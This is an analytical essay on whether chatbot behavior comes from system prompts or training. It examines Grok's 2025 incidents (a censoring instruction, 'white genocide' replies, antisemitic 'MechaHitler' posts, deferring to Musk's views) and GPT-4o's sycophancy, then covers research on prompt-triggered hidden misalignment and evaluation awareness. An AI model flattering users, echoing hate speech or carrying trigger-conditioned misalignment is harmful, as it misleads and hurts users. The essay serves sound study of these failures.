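Shortly after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and it named Donald Trump. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI had not yet found the root cause when it added a line to the prompt to keep Grok from commenting on such cases, and it promised a permanent fix once it had.

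Within days, users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation saw its visible reasoning mention an instruction not to name Musk or Trump. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) reports reproducing this once, but by Sunday 23 February Grok was naming Trump again. The instruction told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed it on X. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, he said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out.

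Most of this account is well supported. Users had the prompt text, journalists saw the behavior, and the company confirmed the instruction. Euronews then checked the repair, and Grok again answered "Elon Musk" without hedging (Jones, 2025, *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*). Outsiders could not check who had made the edit, or why.

The line also affected Grok's answers less than the headlines implied. In an archived conversation that Jones describes, Grok disclosed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender" for biggest spreader. The instruction restricted Grok's sources, but the model could presumably still draw on what it had learned in training.

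In April the answers changed again, this time without a known prompt edit. The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 would no longer name Musk or Trump, even when the question was rephrased. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or an adjustment to the output. But since both models shifted in the same direction, a change to a component they shared, such as the search tool, is at least as plausible as retraining both. xAI did not yet have a public archive of its prompts, so outsiders could not rule out a prompt edit either.

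### May: an edit that xAI described but did not show

On 14 May the Grok account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions, such as ones about a baseball player's salary, a picture of a dog and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC got similar replies when it tried, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted.

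After ignoring reporters for more than a day, xAI announced that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the X account's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's output around the clock.

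Grok's replies fit the explanation of a prompt edit well. A bias from training would usually show when a user raises the subject, and it would not start and stop within a day unless the company replaced the weights. An instruction in the prompt can affect any answer, even one about baseball. Grok's own statements about its instructions were useless as evidence because they conflicted. In some replies it wrote that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, but when CNBC asked whether its makers had programmed it to promote the idea, it answered that they had not.

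heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes the promised GitHub files as mostly technical instructions, with no sign of an attempt to influence content. The files therefore showed outsiders the ordinary prompt but not the edit that xAI blamed. A text of the edit circulated, but it came from Grok's output, so it has all the weaknesses of an extracted prompt.

In a second episode, on 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust and suggested that politics might have shaped it. The circulating text included an instruction to be skeptical of mainstream narratives, so The Decoder thought the reply might be a side effect of the same edit. That is plausible, and if the official wording had been available, anyone could have tested it by asking Grok about the Holocaust with and without the edit. The timing also matters, because the edit could not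 have caused the reply if xAI had already restored the old prompt by then.

### July: sixteen hours and three lines

In June, Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July, xAI had added lines to Grok's published prompt telling it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid well-substantiated claims that are politically incorrect. On the morning of 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported complaints that Grok's answers had moved to the right.

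Grok posted far worse that day. It linked Jewish surnames to "extreme leftist activism", named Adolf Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself MechaHitler (Maginative, 2025). xAI paused the account's replies that evening.

xAI took four days to give its explanation. In its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), the company mentioned training for truth-seeking and updating the model. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. In an apology on 12 July, xAI traced the posts to a software update from about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI wrote that the update had added "deprecated instructions" (old ones no longer meant for use) to Grok's input for 16 hours.

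xAI identified the harmful lines by ablation. In a prompt ablation, a researcher removes one part of a prompt, holds the rest fixed and looks for a change in the replies. xAI named three lines:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not fear offending politically correct people.
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

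xAI concluded that three lines in the prompt had led Grok to put engagement above its "core values" and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. Ablation, which means removing lines and comparing the replies, is the right method for this question. But xAI did not report how many such replies Grok gave with and without each line, so readers cannot tell whether one line was enough or all three were needed.

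Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people was missing from xAI's published prompts. Gruber (2025), another technology writer, concluded that xAI does not publish all its prompt changes. xAI's account could still be true, because instructions inserted upstream by old code would have bypassed the published files. Outsiders, however, have only xAI's word that this happened. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits the company with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts, but those releases are of little help when the text at fault entered by another route.

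Outsiders who relied on the public files blamed different words than xAI did. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* pointed to the published lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims. xAI removed the latter on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). But those lines had been in place for at least a day before the update. Neumann and colleagues reproduce a 12 July change that again allowed Grok to be politically incorrect if its claims were well substantiated, so xAI evidently did not regard that permission as the main cause. The published lines may still have contributed, since they were in force at the same time as the old ones.

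### How xAI and Musk could both be right

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the apology blamed the prompt, not the underlying language model. On the same day, Musk posted that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing answers and MechaHitler. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to do it with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the general model that a company trains first and then builds its products on.

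xAI's engineers had asked why Grok's behavior changed for 16 hours from 7 July, whereas Musk was asking the wider question of why no prompt produced the politics he wanted. Both explanations can still be true of those 16 hours, because an instruction can only act through what the model has learned. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. To follow an instruction to match the tone of an extremist post, a model must have learned in training how extremists write, including the insinuating phrase "every damn time" that Grok attached to a Jewish surname.

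Suppose researchers ran the same hostile threads through two models, each with and without the old instructions.

| Model | Antisemitic replies without the old instructions (invented) | With them (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on unfiltered posts | 1 in 1,000 | 200 in 1,000 |
| Trained on filtered text | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 |

An engineer who has only the unfiltered model sees the rate rise from 1 to 200 when the instructions are added, and reasonably blames the prompt. Another who keeps the instructions fixed and switches to the filtered model sees the rate fall from 200 to 5, and blames the training data. Neither is wrong, because most of the 200 replies required both the instructions and the unfiltered training data.

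There is some indirect evidence that Grok's training contributed. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models first learn from unfiltered online data and that xAI's changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material from it. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that Grok's training data included posts from X. But Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* points out that gradual changes in training data would not explain why Grok changed so suddenly. Something else triggered the change that week, and the training data could at most have determined what behavior it triggered.

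The conversation was a third factor. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from X threads involving Grok, dating from March to early October 2025. Software flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, and three people then read each flagged reply. The toxic replies tended to occur when a user had asked Grok to play a character or when Grok had picked up the slang and profanity of a hostile user. One of the insults dates from 17 March, almost four months before the old instructions went live.

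Grok therefore tended to copy its users outside those 16 hours too. This may be a trained disposition, although other prompts in use over those months could also have encouraged it. The data provide little evidence about 8 July itself, because platform moderators may have removed the worst posts before the researchers could collect them. The software flagged no identity attacks, which suggests that the collection is missing much of what Grok posted that day or that the software failed to recognize it.

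### Attempts to reproduce the behavior

The New York Times came closest to an outside test when its reporters queried Grok through the API, using the system prompts that xAI had used on various dates. They asked 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarizes the results. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok gave no verdict with the 16 May prompt. With the early July prompt that encouraged politically incorrect claims, it answered that data linked the left to more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's edits had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions.

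Grok's answers shifted in different directions. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* adds that xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts moved the answers markedly to the left, and that the company undid this within days. Over the months the reporters covered, the answers became more conservative on economic issues but more left-wing on social ones.

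If the reporters used the same weights each time, the prompts caused these shifts, and the results are much better evidence than a comparison of old posts on X. The results also partly support Musk's complaint, since answers on social issues moved the opposite way from those on economic ones. But they do not reproduce the events of 8 July. The survey questions lack the hostile threads that Grok was supposedly copying, and the published prompts lack at least one of the three lines that xAI blamed.

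Nobody seems to have published an attempt to reproduce the antisemitic posts themselves. A faithful attempt would need the checkpoint running that day, the threads and the complete old instructions, but xAI has quoted only fragments of the instructions. Those fragments are also inconsistent in Willison's copy of the statement, where xAI quotes the line about understanding a post's tone and then discusses an instruction to "follow the tone and context", a phrase that appears in none of the three quoted lines.

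A researcher could still run a rougher but informative test by adding the three lines to the published prompt of early July, feeding in threads that survive as screenshots, and collecting several hundred replies with and without the lines. If hateful replies appeared only with the lines, that would be good evidence for xAI's account. If none appeared, the reason could be the missing instructions or a different checkpoint.

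A group of House members also wrote to xAI to ask why observers should not conclude that the posts reflected Grok's training data and weights, according to Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025). xAI's head of legal affairs replied that the cause was an "unintended update" and "a bug, plain and simple", Jewish Insider later reported. Lawmakers asked in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) what checks xAI had introduced after May and whether tests before the July release had shown warning signs. The answers would have helped to establish whether the cause was a stray instruction or a known weakness of the model. Senator Jacky Rosen, who co-led a Senate letter on the posts, later complained that xAI had answered none of the letter's questions, according to her office.

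### Grok 4 and the search for Musk's opinions

That same month, users of the new Grok 4 model noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanding a one-word answer. The model searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, the model searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine", so chance played a part.

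Willison asked the model for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and found no order to consult Musk in either, though that would have been the obvious explanation. The prompt did include an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy, and it opened by identifying the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. Willison guessed that the model connected its identification as an xAI model with the fact that Musk owns xAI, and so searched for Musk's opinion when a question called for an opinion.

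Grok's answer also changed with the wording of the question. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of the two sides. A single pair of runs proves little, but it fits the guess. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that Grok searched for Musk's views on immigration but not on the best type of mango, which also fits.

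On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. When users asked Grok what it thought, it reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. A related fault arose when users asked for its surname. Grok had none, so it searched the web and picked up the MechaHitler meme.

xAI repaired both faults by adding instructions. One told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another, which Willison (2025) found in a separate file, told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. No known line had told Grok to consult Musk, yet a new line could tell it to stop. xAI seems to have seen the difference, because The Decoder reports that it also intended to correct the searching in the model itself.

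### GPT-4o: a new prompt first, then the old model

OpenAI had faced the reverse situation in April 2025, when the prompt was part of the remedy but not the suspected cause. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

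OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update.

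By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

If OpenAI had stopped after adding instructions to the prompt on Sunday night, outsiders could easily have concluded that a bad prompt was to blame. The rollback is better evidence that training was the cause, but it is imperfect. The update combined several changes, including some to the use of memory and fresher data, so removing them all cannot show which one caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not specify in it whether Sunday's instructions stayed in the prompt after the rollback. If they did, they could account for some of the final improvement.

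Neumann and colleagues cite both GPT-4o and the July Grok posts to show how strongly a prompt edit can alter behavior. That is fair, but xAI said that instructions had introduced the fault, while OpenAI used instructions to reduce a fault that it traced to training.

### From a successful fix to a cause

A fix is a kind of experiment, since the company changes something and the behavior stops. How much can be learned from it depends on what the company changed and what else it changed at the same time.

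| Case | Fix | What success would show about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grok on the death penalty, February | New line against commenting | Almost nothing |
| Grok on Musk and Trump, February | Removal of a known line | The line was probably responsible |
| Grok on "white genocide", May | Return to the earlier prompt | The edit was probably responsible, but its wording remains unofficial |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July | Old instructions removed, system rebuilt, posts screened for hate speech | At least one of these changes helped |
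| Grok 4's searches for Musk, July | New line calling for independent analysis | An instruction can override the habit |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, April | New prompt, then earlier weights | Something in the update was probably responsible |

Removing a line is informative because it returns the model to a state in which the behavior had been absent, whereas adding a line creates a new state. For example, an instruction to be brief will shorten the answers of a model that training made long-winded, but the shorter answers don't show that the lack of that instruction caused the long ones.

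The July fix is the hardest to interpret. xAI says it removed the old code and "refactored the entire system", and it had already announced that it would block hate speech before Grok posts it. A filter alone could have stopped the public posts, even if the model kept generating the same text. The ablation xAI says it ran is stronger evidence, because testers can change one line at a time and then restore it to see whether the behavior returns, but outsiders have only the company's report of the result.

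Companies also have a reason to blame the prompt rather than training. A bad line in a prompt is easy to remove, and a company can present it as one employee's mistake or a stray piece of code, whereas a fault in training casts doubt on the model itself and may take months to correct. OpenAI accepted the more embarrassing cause, so its explanation deserves slightly more trust. xAI's explanation was more convenient for the company, though it may be just as accurate.

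## Does an empty system prompt show a model's trained defaults?

A company's system prompt may be shaping an assistant's replies. To remove that influence, a researcher can query the model through the API without a system prompt and treat the replies as its trained defaults.

An empty system prompt has several advantages as a baseline. If the model still flatters users without the company's prompt, the flattery doesn't depend on that prompt. Anyone can repeat the test without obtaining a secret text, and researchers can compare several models under what looks like the same condition. They also don't have to choose a prompt of their own, which critics might suspect of favoring one conclusion. Results are fairly stable too. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), repeated questions got the same result 97.2% of the time through the bare API and 94.8%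 in the chatbot interface.

Testing a model with an empty system prompt is a good way to find out whether a behavior depends on one particular prompt, but it is much less reliable for showing what the model learned in training.

### When "empty" is not empty

A researcher who leaves out the system message may send one anyway. The chat template for Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, contains a default sentence, which Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) quotes. According to the code in *chat template.jinja*, the template inserts the sentence only when the conversation has no system message. If the researcher supplies a system message with no text in it, the template uses the empty text. Three methods that a paper might describe as "no system prompt" therefore give Qwen2.5 different input:

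| What the researcher does | What the model reads before the user's turn |
|---|---|
| Omits the system message | "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." |
| Sends an empty string as the system message | The markers of a system message with nothing between them |
| Writes the token sequence by hand without a system message | Nothing |

Such defaults can make a comparison between models unequal. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the template for the Dream models added "You are a helpful assistant" to each test question, while the template for the LLaDA models added no system message.

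Meta's Llama template adds dates to the system prompt. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) removed two lines from the template, one giving the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023 and the other giving the current date as 23 July 2024. The researchers were already using their own system text, so the template evidently adds dates to custom prompts as well.

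Besides the reasoning effort and knowledge cutoff mentioned earlier, the system message that OpenAI (2025) specifies for gpt-oss gives the current date and identifies the model as ChatGPT. What most people call the system prompt goes into a separate developer message, so omitting the developer message doesn't remove the ChatGPT identity. The date depends on the software. A printout in *Chat template differs from OpenAI's. Is it expected?* shows OpenAI's template inserting 28 August 2025, whereas *chat-prompts 0.35.2*, an independent software library, hard-codes 6 August 2025. Two people could therefore run the same weights on the same day and unknowingly give the model different dates.

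The text that a chat template adds by default also changes between versions. Qwen's *Key Concepts* states that its models have had no default system message since Qwen3. Qwen3 can still name its creator, as Hugging Face points out, so it must have learned that in training. But *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, an August 2026 page by scchow that offers a modified template, reports that the official template for the newer Qwen 3.8 adds text again. It defaults to the highest reasoning effort and inserts an instruction to think carefully, check assumptions and consider alternatives. A tester who knew only that Qwen had dropped its default message could mistake the resulting caution for a trained habit.

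Adding a tool can also change the default prompt. xiezipeng pointed out in *system prompt* that one Qwen template added its instructions to be harmless and think step by step only when tools were available. A maintainer reported a fix, so results from before and after it may not be comparable.

With downloadable models, researchers can settle the matter by printing the exact token sequence that the model receives and publishing it with their results.

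### Hidden text in commercial APIs

Researchers can't see the full input to a commercial model, but they can sometimes detect text the provider has added. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the right date in French. A model can't learn today's date from training, so OpenAI must have supplied the date, and Willison's prompt did not replace it.

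The rest of the hidden text is less certain. *TO OPENAI*, a complaint on the company's developer forum, reproduces a message that contains a knowledge cutoff, the date, a statement that the model is "an AI assistant accessed via an API", and an instruction to avoid heavy formatting such as tables unless the user asks for it. The message is an extracted prompt and has all the weaknesses of such copies. If the copy is accurate, a researcher who counted tables in GPT-5's replies "without a system prompt" was partly measuring the effect of OpenAI's formatting rule.

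Developers in another thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, asked for a way to switch off or override the date, because otherwise their tests can't match the conditions in which their products run. The same thread contains a later version of the hidden text, which sets defaults for formatting, length and tone and includes an instruction to "engage warmly". A model's warmth in an API test could therefore come from a prompt that the tester did not write and could not remove.

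Anthropic says that updates to its app prompt don't apply to the API, but this doesn't rule out other added text. Access through a reseller is riskier, because the scan of OpenRouter described earlier found hidden system prompts at some access points.

### No prompt is still a context

If the system prompt really is empty, the reply is a draw from $p(y \mid s = \varnothing, c; \theta)$ in the notation used earlier, where $\varnothing$ stands for no text. This is a conditional distribution like those for other prompts, and nothing in the mathematics makes it the model's natural state.

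Deployed models normally receive a system prompt, as *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) points out, so a conversation without one looks more like a test or a developer trying out a model than a customer using a product. The model may adjust its replies accordingly, much as its political answers can depend on who seems to be asking.

A model may recognize that a question resembles a benchmark item, or it may infer that the user is testing it. Neither implies the other, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) separates them in its instructions for grading a model's reasoning. A famous benchmark question will look familiar under any system prompt, but a missing prompt could plausibly make the model more likely to infer that the user is testing it. A researcher could check this by asking the same questions with no prompt and with an ordinary deployment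 prompt, then counting how often the model's reasoning mentions a test.

That check requires access to the model's reasoning. Many providers show only a summary of it or nothing at all, so *Propensity Inference* (2026) analyzes such remarks for only a subset of models. A model may also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

Training may have included few conversations without a system prompt, so a model's behavior without one could be a poor guide to its behavior with one. Outsiders rarely know what share of the training conversations had no system prompt. For gpt-oss, OpenAI recommends staying as close as possible to its standard system message for the best performance. Removing that message gives a researcher a cleaner baseline but may make the model less capable.

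### When training has absorbed a prompt

An empty prompt removes instructions from the current input, but not the effects of instructions that a company used in training. Context distillation is designed to produce such effects.

The technique comes from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They began with a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. They then trained a model to behave without this prompt as it had with it, by minimizing

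$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big).$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model being trained. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they match.

Training a model on the prompt's text would have a different result. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model predicts 64 next when the list is in its prompt. If it has been trained on the list instead, it will continue the counting pattern once someone begins it, but it won't predict 64 at the start of a new conversation.

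Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use a newer version in which the model learns from its own replies:

1. A "student" model receives a question without the system prompt and writes a reply.
2. A "teacher", often a frozen copy of the same model, receives the system prompt, the question and the student's reply.
3. At each point in the reply, the software compares the probabilities that the two models give to possible next tokens.
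4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. After many questions, the student can work without the prompt.

Ye and colleagues applied this to a prompt for classifying harmful content. Llama-3.2-3B was right 30.7% of the time without the prompt and 69.5% with it. After distillation, it was right 83.1% of the time without the prompt.

An outsider who tested only the final model with an empty prompt would see the 83.1%. They could correctly say that the skill is in the weights, but they would be wrong to add that nobody had instructed the model to do this, because a written prompt guided the training. A habit can also spread less deliberately in training, from conversations with one personality prompt to conversations without it.

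Restoring the prompt can be even more misleading. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts and other guidance into models in 14 configurations, then restored the original text. Accuracy fell in eight of them, and the models often gave wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without the text. This is probably because distillation had trained only the models' behavior without the prompt.

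A researcher who compared such a model with and without its prompt would conclude that the prompt harms performance, even though the prompt was the source of the skill. In some other configurations, restoring the prompt made little difference, so the researcher might have dismissed it as irrelevant. Comparison with an empty prompt measures the prompt's effect on the model with its current weights, which can differ greatly from what the prompt contributed to the model's development.

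### Dispositions that an empty prompt misses

Training can also produce behavior that appears only under certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this with models trained on insecure code. Such training can make a model misbehave on topics unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary, helpful conversations.

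With no system prompt, the models seemed almost free of misalignment. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. The researchers then added a system prompt that told the models to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. With this prompt, misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, even when only 20% of the training data was insecure code. The prompt resembled the coding tasks from training but didn't ask for anything harmful.

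A bland system prompt is no more reliable a baseline than an empty one. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code under a system prompt that called them malicious and evil. The aim was to tie the bad behavior to that prompt so that it would not appear elsewhere. The models behaved well with no system prompt and with one that called them helpful, honest and harmless. But some of the misbehavior returned when the prompt was either "You write insecure code" or "You write secure code".

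Dubiński and colleagues tried more prompts on GPT-4.1 models trained this way. One of the strongest triggers closely matched two of the three lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, including the one that began "tell it like it is". The same prompt did not cause misbehavior in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code. This shows that whether such a prompt causes harmful behavior can depend on the model's weights, but it doesn't show that Grok had similar training.

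A system prompt can also trigger trained behavior when it means the opposite of the prompt used in training. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer questions in a particular format as Hitler would, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Asked for their name in that format without a system prompt, most of the models said "Hitler" at most 1% of the time. With the training prompt restored, they said it almost every time. Several also said it often when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

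These are small, artificial experiments in which the researchers planted the behavior and knew what to look for. They can't show how common such dispositions are in commercial models, but they do show that not seeing a disposition with an empty system prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks it.

### No prompt, a generic prompt and a working prompt

*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) offers some evidence that a line such as "You are a helpful assistant" has the same effect as an empty prompt, which would make hidden defaults matter less. Usama and Chang ran 17 open-weight models on 100 questions, with no system prompt and with 20 short ones, and compared the models' internal activity. They counted a layer of the model as changed by a prompt if a similarity score fell below 0.95, where 1 means identical patterns. In the 14 smaller models, minimal prompts changed 4.9% of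 layers on average, compared with 50.3% for persona prompts such as "grumpy old man". Across all 17 models, those whose layers changed more also tended to change their replies more.

However, six of the models were Qwen2.5 models, and Usama and Chang used the official chat templates. If they omitted the system message for their baseline, those six models received the Qwen sentence. Prompts changed between 4% and 20% of layers in the Qwen2.5 models, but at least 31% in all but one of the others. Part of that gap could be because the Qwen2.5 baseline already contained a prompt.

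Prompts written for a specific task can have less predictable effects. *Phare* (2025) tested how reliably models used tools, with and without a system prompt that explained what to do. Some models scored higher with the prompt and others scored lower. A ranking based on empty prompts might therefore not hold once the models are deployed.

Some measurements probably carry over better than others. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones from its general willingness to refuse. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and $z$ the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

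$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A higher $d'$ means that a model's refusals better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a lower $c$ means that it refuses more of both. Across 13 models, $c$ averaged 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering. With $d'$ at 2.4, roughly the average, a $c$ of 0.302 corresponds to refusing about 82% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones, and a $c$ of 0.553 corresponds to about 74% and 4%.

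Prompts had much smaller and less consistent effects on $d'$, which depended mostly on the model. An empty-prompt estimate of $d'$ may therefore reflect a lasting property of the model, whereas an empty-prompt refusal rate could change once a developer adds a prompt. However, Gupta and Tanwisuth left their no-prompt baseline out of the main tests, and they tried the three commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each. Their automatic grader also agreed with a human rater on only 72 of 105 responses from those models.

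A more informative design includes all three conditions. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) compares an empty prompt, "You are a helpful assistant" and prompts written for the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The longest court prompt repeats the next longest and adds explicit permission to reproduce sensitive content. If a model refuses to translate a violent passage with the shorter prompt but translates it with the longer one, the added permission is probably responsible. An empty prompt alone could show only that the model refuses when it has no information about the setting.

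### What to call the baseline

"Default behavior" is a poor name for a model's behavior under an empty system prompt, because readers could take it to mean the behavior of the consumer product with its default system prompt. "The model's true behavior" is worse, because it implies that one input is more authentic than the rest.

A researcher who has checked that an open-weight model's full token sequence contains no system text can fairly describe the results as "trained behavior without a system prompt." The replies can then depend only on the weights, the chat format, the user's messages and the sampling settings. For a commercial model, the researcher can make only a weaker claim, such as "API behavior without a developer-supplied prompt," which is accurate even if the provider adds its own text.

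Researchers who use either label should also give the checkpoint, the date and how they left the prompt empty. For example, a researcher might write that a certain checkpoint, queried through the API in November 2026 with the system message omitted, opened with praise in 70 of 100 replies. That result alone would not show that the praise is a trained disposition.

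## How can varying the system prompt isolate a trained disposition?

A researcher can test how much a habit depends on the system prompt by keeping the weights fixed and changing only the prompt. If a checkpoint opens with praise in 70 of 100 replies without a system prompt, and does the same under fifty different system prompts, the habit doesn't depend on any one of the fifty, and training is its most likely source. If the rate instead varies between 5 and 95 in 100, the prompt strongly affects it.

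Testing a second model on the same questions helps, because if both models praise the same business plans, the plans may simply be good.

### Designing the experiment

1. Choose one checkpoint of each model. Keep the temperature, reasoning effort, tools and length limit the same throughout.
2. State the range of prompts that the claim will cover, such as "English customer-service prompts that don't mention tone".
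3. Draw prompts from that range by a rule set in advance, such as every tenth prompt in a collection of 500. Add the empty prompt as one more condition.
4. Ask every question under every prompt several times, in a new conversation each time.
5. Strip the prompt and the model's name from the replies and shuffle them, so that whoever scores them doesn't know which condition they came from.
6. Estimate how much of the variation comes from the model, the prompt, the combination of the two, and chance.

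The second step takes the most judgment. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains it with generalizability theory, a statistical method long used to study human examiners. The researcher first decides which conditions are equally acceptable for the purpose. Kishore studies how AI models grade language learners, where a reworded instruction that adds a grading criterion counts as a different instrument. Similarly, in a study of praise, adding "be encouraging" to a customer-service prompt creates a different prompt rather than a rewording of the same one.

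Scoring can create differences that have nothing to do with the model under test. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one AI grader scored replies under 12 versions of its instructions, and the share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Messing (2026) analyzed a safety benchmark in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* and found that prompt wording hardly mattered, but the choice among three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result. The graders and their instructions therefore have to stay the same in every condition.

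Repeating one system prompt is a poor substitute for testing many. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested 60 models in scenes where a user pushed over four turns, always with the same short system prompt. Two runs of a scene agreed about 90% of the time on whether the model had kept its position. This is good evidence that the models behave consistently under that prompt, but not that they would under others.

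The arithmetic is simple for a single model. With $P$ prompts and $R$ replies per prompt, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{PR},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the spread between prompts and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the spread between replies to the same prompt. More replies per prompt reduce only the second term. Suppose the spread between prompts is 12 percentage points and the spread between individual yes-or-no replies is 50. A thousand replies under one prompt give a standard error of about 12 points. The same thousand spread over 20 prompts give about 3.

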